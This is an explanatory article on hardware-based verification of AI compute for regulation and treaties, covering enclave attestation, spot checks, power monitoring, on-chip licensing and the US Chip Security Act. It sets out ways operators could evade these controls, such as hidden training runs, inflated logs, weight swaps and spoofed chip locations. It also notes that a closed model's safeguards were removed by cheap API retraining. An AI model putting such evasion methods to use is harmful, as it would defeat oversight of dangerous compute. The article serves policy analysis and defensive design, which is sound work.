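Suppose a regulator requires a developer to run its model only with an approved misuse filter. The developer or its cloud provider hosts the machines, and both have to obey the regulator's law. The regulator can demand attestation reports from every server that runs the model. If a report is missing, the regulator can send inspectors, question employees and impose a fine. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) expects companies to cheat mostly through software, for example by altering firmware that a chip doesn't check properly. A company could also afford the cheap physical attacks on enclaves, but an employee might report it, and the fine could easily exceed whatever the company saved by cheating.

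Lending a model to an ally resembles the invented case, with one government backing the owner and another backing the data centre. The Future of Life Institute suggested such loans as a future use of its 2023 demonstration. The lender mainly risks theft of the weights, either by the ally or by a third country's spies inside the ally's data centre. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so if the United States is the lender, the companies that vouch for the enclave are subject to the lender's law, and the hardware gives the ally less assurance than it gives the lender. The lender could also refuse to renew the key during a dispute.

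Under a treaty between rivals, the state under inspection hosts the machines and may have had the chips for years before an inspector arrives. It can pay for laboratories that edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam. Ansari thinks such attacks won't scale to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state getting a backdoor into a whole production run. But stolen attestation keys can be used to fake attestations from many chips, unless the inspectors keep a register of every chip's identification number.

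Ansari argues that a treaty could rely on breakable chips as long as they show signs of tampering. This approach follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections, surveillance and records of nuclear material to make cheating likely to be detected. The comparison seems weaker for keys, since a state could copy one in minutes and remove the equipment before inspectors arrived.

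| | Regulator and developer | Lender and ally | Rivals under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The developer or its cloud provider | The ally, or a company there | The state under inspection |
| Chipmakers | Foreign, unless the regulator is American | Under the lender's law, if the lender is American | Probably under one rival's law |
| What an attacker would spend | Less than cheating would save | A state's budget, but the alliance is at stake | A state's budget, with years of access |
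| What needs proof | The model runs with the approved filter | Nobody can copy the weights or read the ally's data | No forbidden model runs anywhere |

### Hidden computation

Attestation covers only a single deployment, and the host can always run a second virtual machine that the first can't detect. Gloria Z, who wrote her post for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a gaping hole in the plan to verify treaties with enclaves. The encryption that hides customers' prompts from a host would also hide the host's forbidden work from an inspector.

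Under NVIDIA's multi-GPU design, the GPUs in an approved enclave can't serve another enclave at the same time. But the host could use other servers, or shut the approved enclave down after it passed inspection.

MIRI has proposed a treaty with a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a data centre declares that its 10,000 GPUs only answer customers' requests, but secretly trains a model on 1% of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each GPU, the sum is:

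hidden speed = 0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

time needed = 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate. The estimate assumes the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 290 days. Even so, to rule out a full-speed run that crosses the threshold within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 31 of the 10,000 GPUs, and four eight-GPU servers hold more than that.

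A state could also spread its hidden GPUs across several sites, such as ten in each of ten data centres. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody knows how well this kind of training works for the most advanced models.

### Declarations and spot checks

Proposals for AI treaties often start with declarations like those states make to the IAEA about their nuclear material. A company would log each workload, stating for example that a certain server used model *M* on input *X* at a certain time to produce output *Y*, with hashes in place of the confidential parts. Gloria Z says that inspectors then have to establish that the entries are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing. An enclave that writes the log can help with the first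 two, but it can't detect whether other servers are keeping logs.

Inspectors could check the entries' accuracy by picking some at random and repeating the work in another enclave that keeps the model and the data private. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry 95% of the time.

A careful cheat would instead overstate the computation in every log entry by 1%. No single entry would look wrong, because Asad and Grunseid's speed tests on protected GPUs varied by about two percentage points between runs. Averaging several hundred repeats could reveal the exaggeration, but only if the inspectors' machines matched the company's very closely. Repeating declared work can't reveal undeclared jobs, so one design sends all of a data centre's encrypted traffic through a gateway, where inspectors pick packets and ask the operator to show which log entry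 each belongs to. A hidden cluster would then have to avoid the gateway. According to Gloria Z, researchers have demonstrated enclave-based checks with a small model on an ordinary processor, but still need to test them on the largest models and in working services.

If a treaty allowed some training, a developer could save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector would repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Ansari reports that current versions of this method are not provably secure.

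Inspectors could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on weights that should be in its memory. Suppose the declared model takes up 150 gigabytes of a B200's memory and the host has swapped it for another. At the normal loading speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, reloading the declared weights would take about three seconds, so a deadline of a tenth of a second would expose the swap. This works only on GPUs that the inspectors know about, and a small second model might still fit in the unused memory.

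Measuring a data centre's electricity use is simpler because operators already do it. But the 100 hidden GPUs in the example would use about as much power as 100 declared ones, so the total might not change. The pattern of use is more informative, since training and answering requests differ in their power use and network traffic. Software has recognised AI training from such signs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to evade detection. The developers of the INTELLECT-1 model trained it on scattered computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which would make the network pattern much harder to spot. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

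Gloria Z hopes that a cheat would have to falsify the logs, memory tests, power readings and network traffic so that they all agree. That would be difficult, but she still lists finding all hidden computation among the problems with no settled design.

### What exists and what needs new chips

Governments could also require chips that enforce rules themselves. One family of designs, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. The second processor could count operations and check a licence. If someone opened the case, it could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

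Another design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would make up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Every circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip eventually stops unless it gets a new licence. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for defences against side channels.

A gentler version would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal speed, so the hidden training run would take almost 32 years.

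*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers. It suggests encrypting the links between chips, which could show inspectors how large a cluster is and even limit its size. It describes privacy, cost, tamper protection and the long wait for new hardware as unsolved problems for all the mechanisms it discusses.

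The table combines Ansari's ratings with Gloria Z's account of recomputation. Ansari based the ratings on published work and personal judgement, not on a survey of experts.

| Tool | State of development | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and cloud companies' usage records | In use | No |
| Power monitoring | In use, for rough estimates | No |
| Software that recognises training | Works when operators cooperate | No |
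| Location checks | Feasible soon | Not for the software version |
| Enclave attestation | On sale, but not secure against states | Not for commercial use |
| Repeating declared work | Small prototypes | No |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Early research | Probably not |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Designs only | Yes |
| FlexHEG processors and off-switches | Designs only | Mostly |
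| Training licences signed by several governments | An idea without a prototype | Probably |

Ansari gives attestation a low rating partly on the grounds that protected GPUs can't yet work together. That claim is out of date for single servers, where NVIDIA now supports eight protected GPUs, but it still largely holds for clusters of many servers.

Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can enforce rules, and that it would take another four years for them to become widespread. If work began in 2026, the chips would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this leverage could weaken by 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or by 2036 in an optimistic one.

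### Hopes and objections

Supporters expect governments to build on existing systems. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have built private AI services because customers want them. An inspector could make nearly the same attestation check as a user's device. A treaty body would then write a checklist for these systems instead of persuading companies to install expensive new ones. People could use the same method to verify that a government wasn't using AI to spy on them.

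This seems a good argument for domestic regulation, but it is much weaker for treaties, because customers have no reason to pay for proof of what the other servers in the building are doing. Gloria Z also concedes that companies gain little from defending their products against hostile states. She expects an attacker would look first for routine carelessness, such as neglected updates.

Sceptics object that inspectors can't fully examine the chips, and that the companies certifying them must obey one country's law. Gloria Z thinks treaty partners probably wouldn't accept chips from a single country as their only evidence. They could require two chips, one made by each side, to sign each report, so that neither side had to rely entirely on the other's manufacturer. But both chips would still depend on the data the GPU sent them about its work.

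A stronger mechanism also gives more power to whoever controls it. If one government could switch off chips around the world, it could use that power in a trade dispute as easily as against a dangerous model. The IAEA can't remotely shut down a nuclear plant, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject remote control of their computers, however well it works. Ansari also cites warnings that established AI companies could use the rules to keep out competitors and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. In one proposal, a large training run would need a licence signed by all or most of a group of governments. This would be shared governance at the level of the chip, but nobody has settled who would belong to the group or what would happen if a member didn't respond.

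Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further and argues that restricting access to weights may make people less safe. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, and the United States and China have almost as many of these regions as the rest of the world combined. Elsewhere, a hospital or ministry can download a small open model, run it on an ordinary server and adapt it to the local language. If governments took away that option without providing another, Gomes expects that users would turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, and that regulators would see less of their activity.

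Gomes points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff used forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade controls, but the first is about chips and the second about public AI services, so neither shows that closing weights caused more harm. Gomes has better evidence that closed weights aren't enough. Researchers removed a closed model's safeguards by retraining it through its API on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A state that lent a sealed model to an ally would therefore also have to control retraining.

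Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and putting the controls in the chips, with rules that a group of states could set. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. Gomes compares this with the phase-out of ozone-damaging gases, which worked even though the gases didn't disappear at once. The comparison may be too generous, because a few old refrigerators did the ozone layer little harm, while 100 old GPUs would be enough for the hidden training run in the example.

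### The Chip Security Act

Current AI rules don't depend on this hardware. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers to report their own computing figures, with no independent technical check.

The closest thing to a hardware requirement is the Chip Security Act, an American bill on exported AI chips. It was introduced in May 2025 and received a 42–0 committee vote in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances looked good.

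US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This wouldn't necessarily require new hardware, because the act's definition also covers software, firmware and physical measures. An August 2025 version from the US House of Representatives (2025) gave the department a year to impose the requirement, using technology already feasible at enactment. The final wording may differ, though Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal.

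A nearby server can check a chip's location by timing the chip's signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A thief who had extracted the chip's key could still reply from the right place while the chip was somewhere else.

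NVIDIA and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the leaders' agreement, NVIDIA announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which American officials could use for audits.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope that tracking will let the United States relax some export controls and send more chips to its partners, which would help with lending models to allies. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the act also requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. That study could lead to stricter hardware rules.

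But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it or what it is computing, so a forbidden customer could still use a chip that is where it should be. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this.
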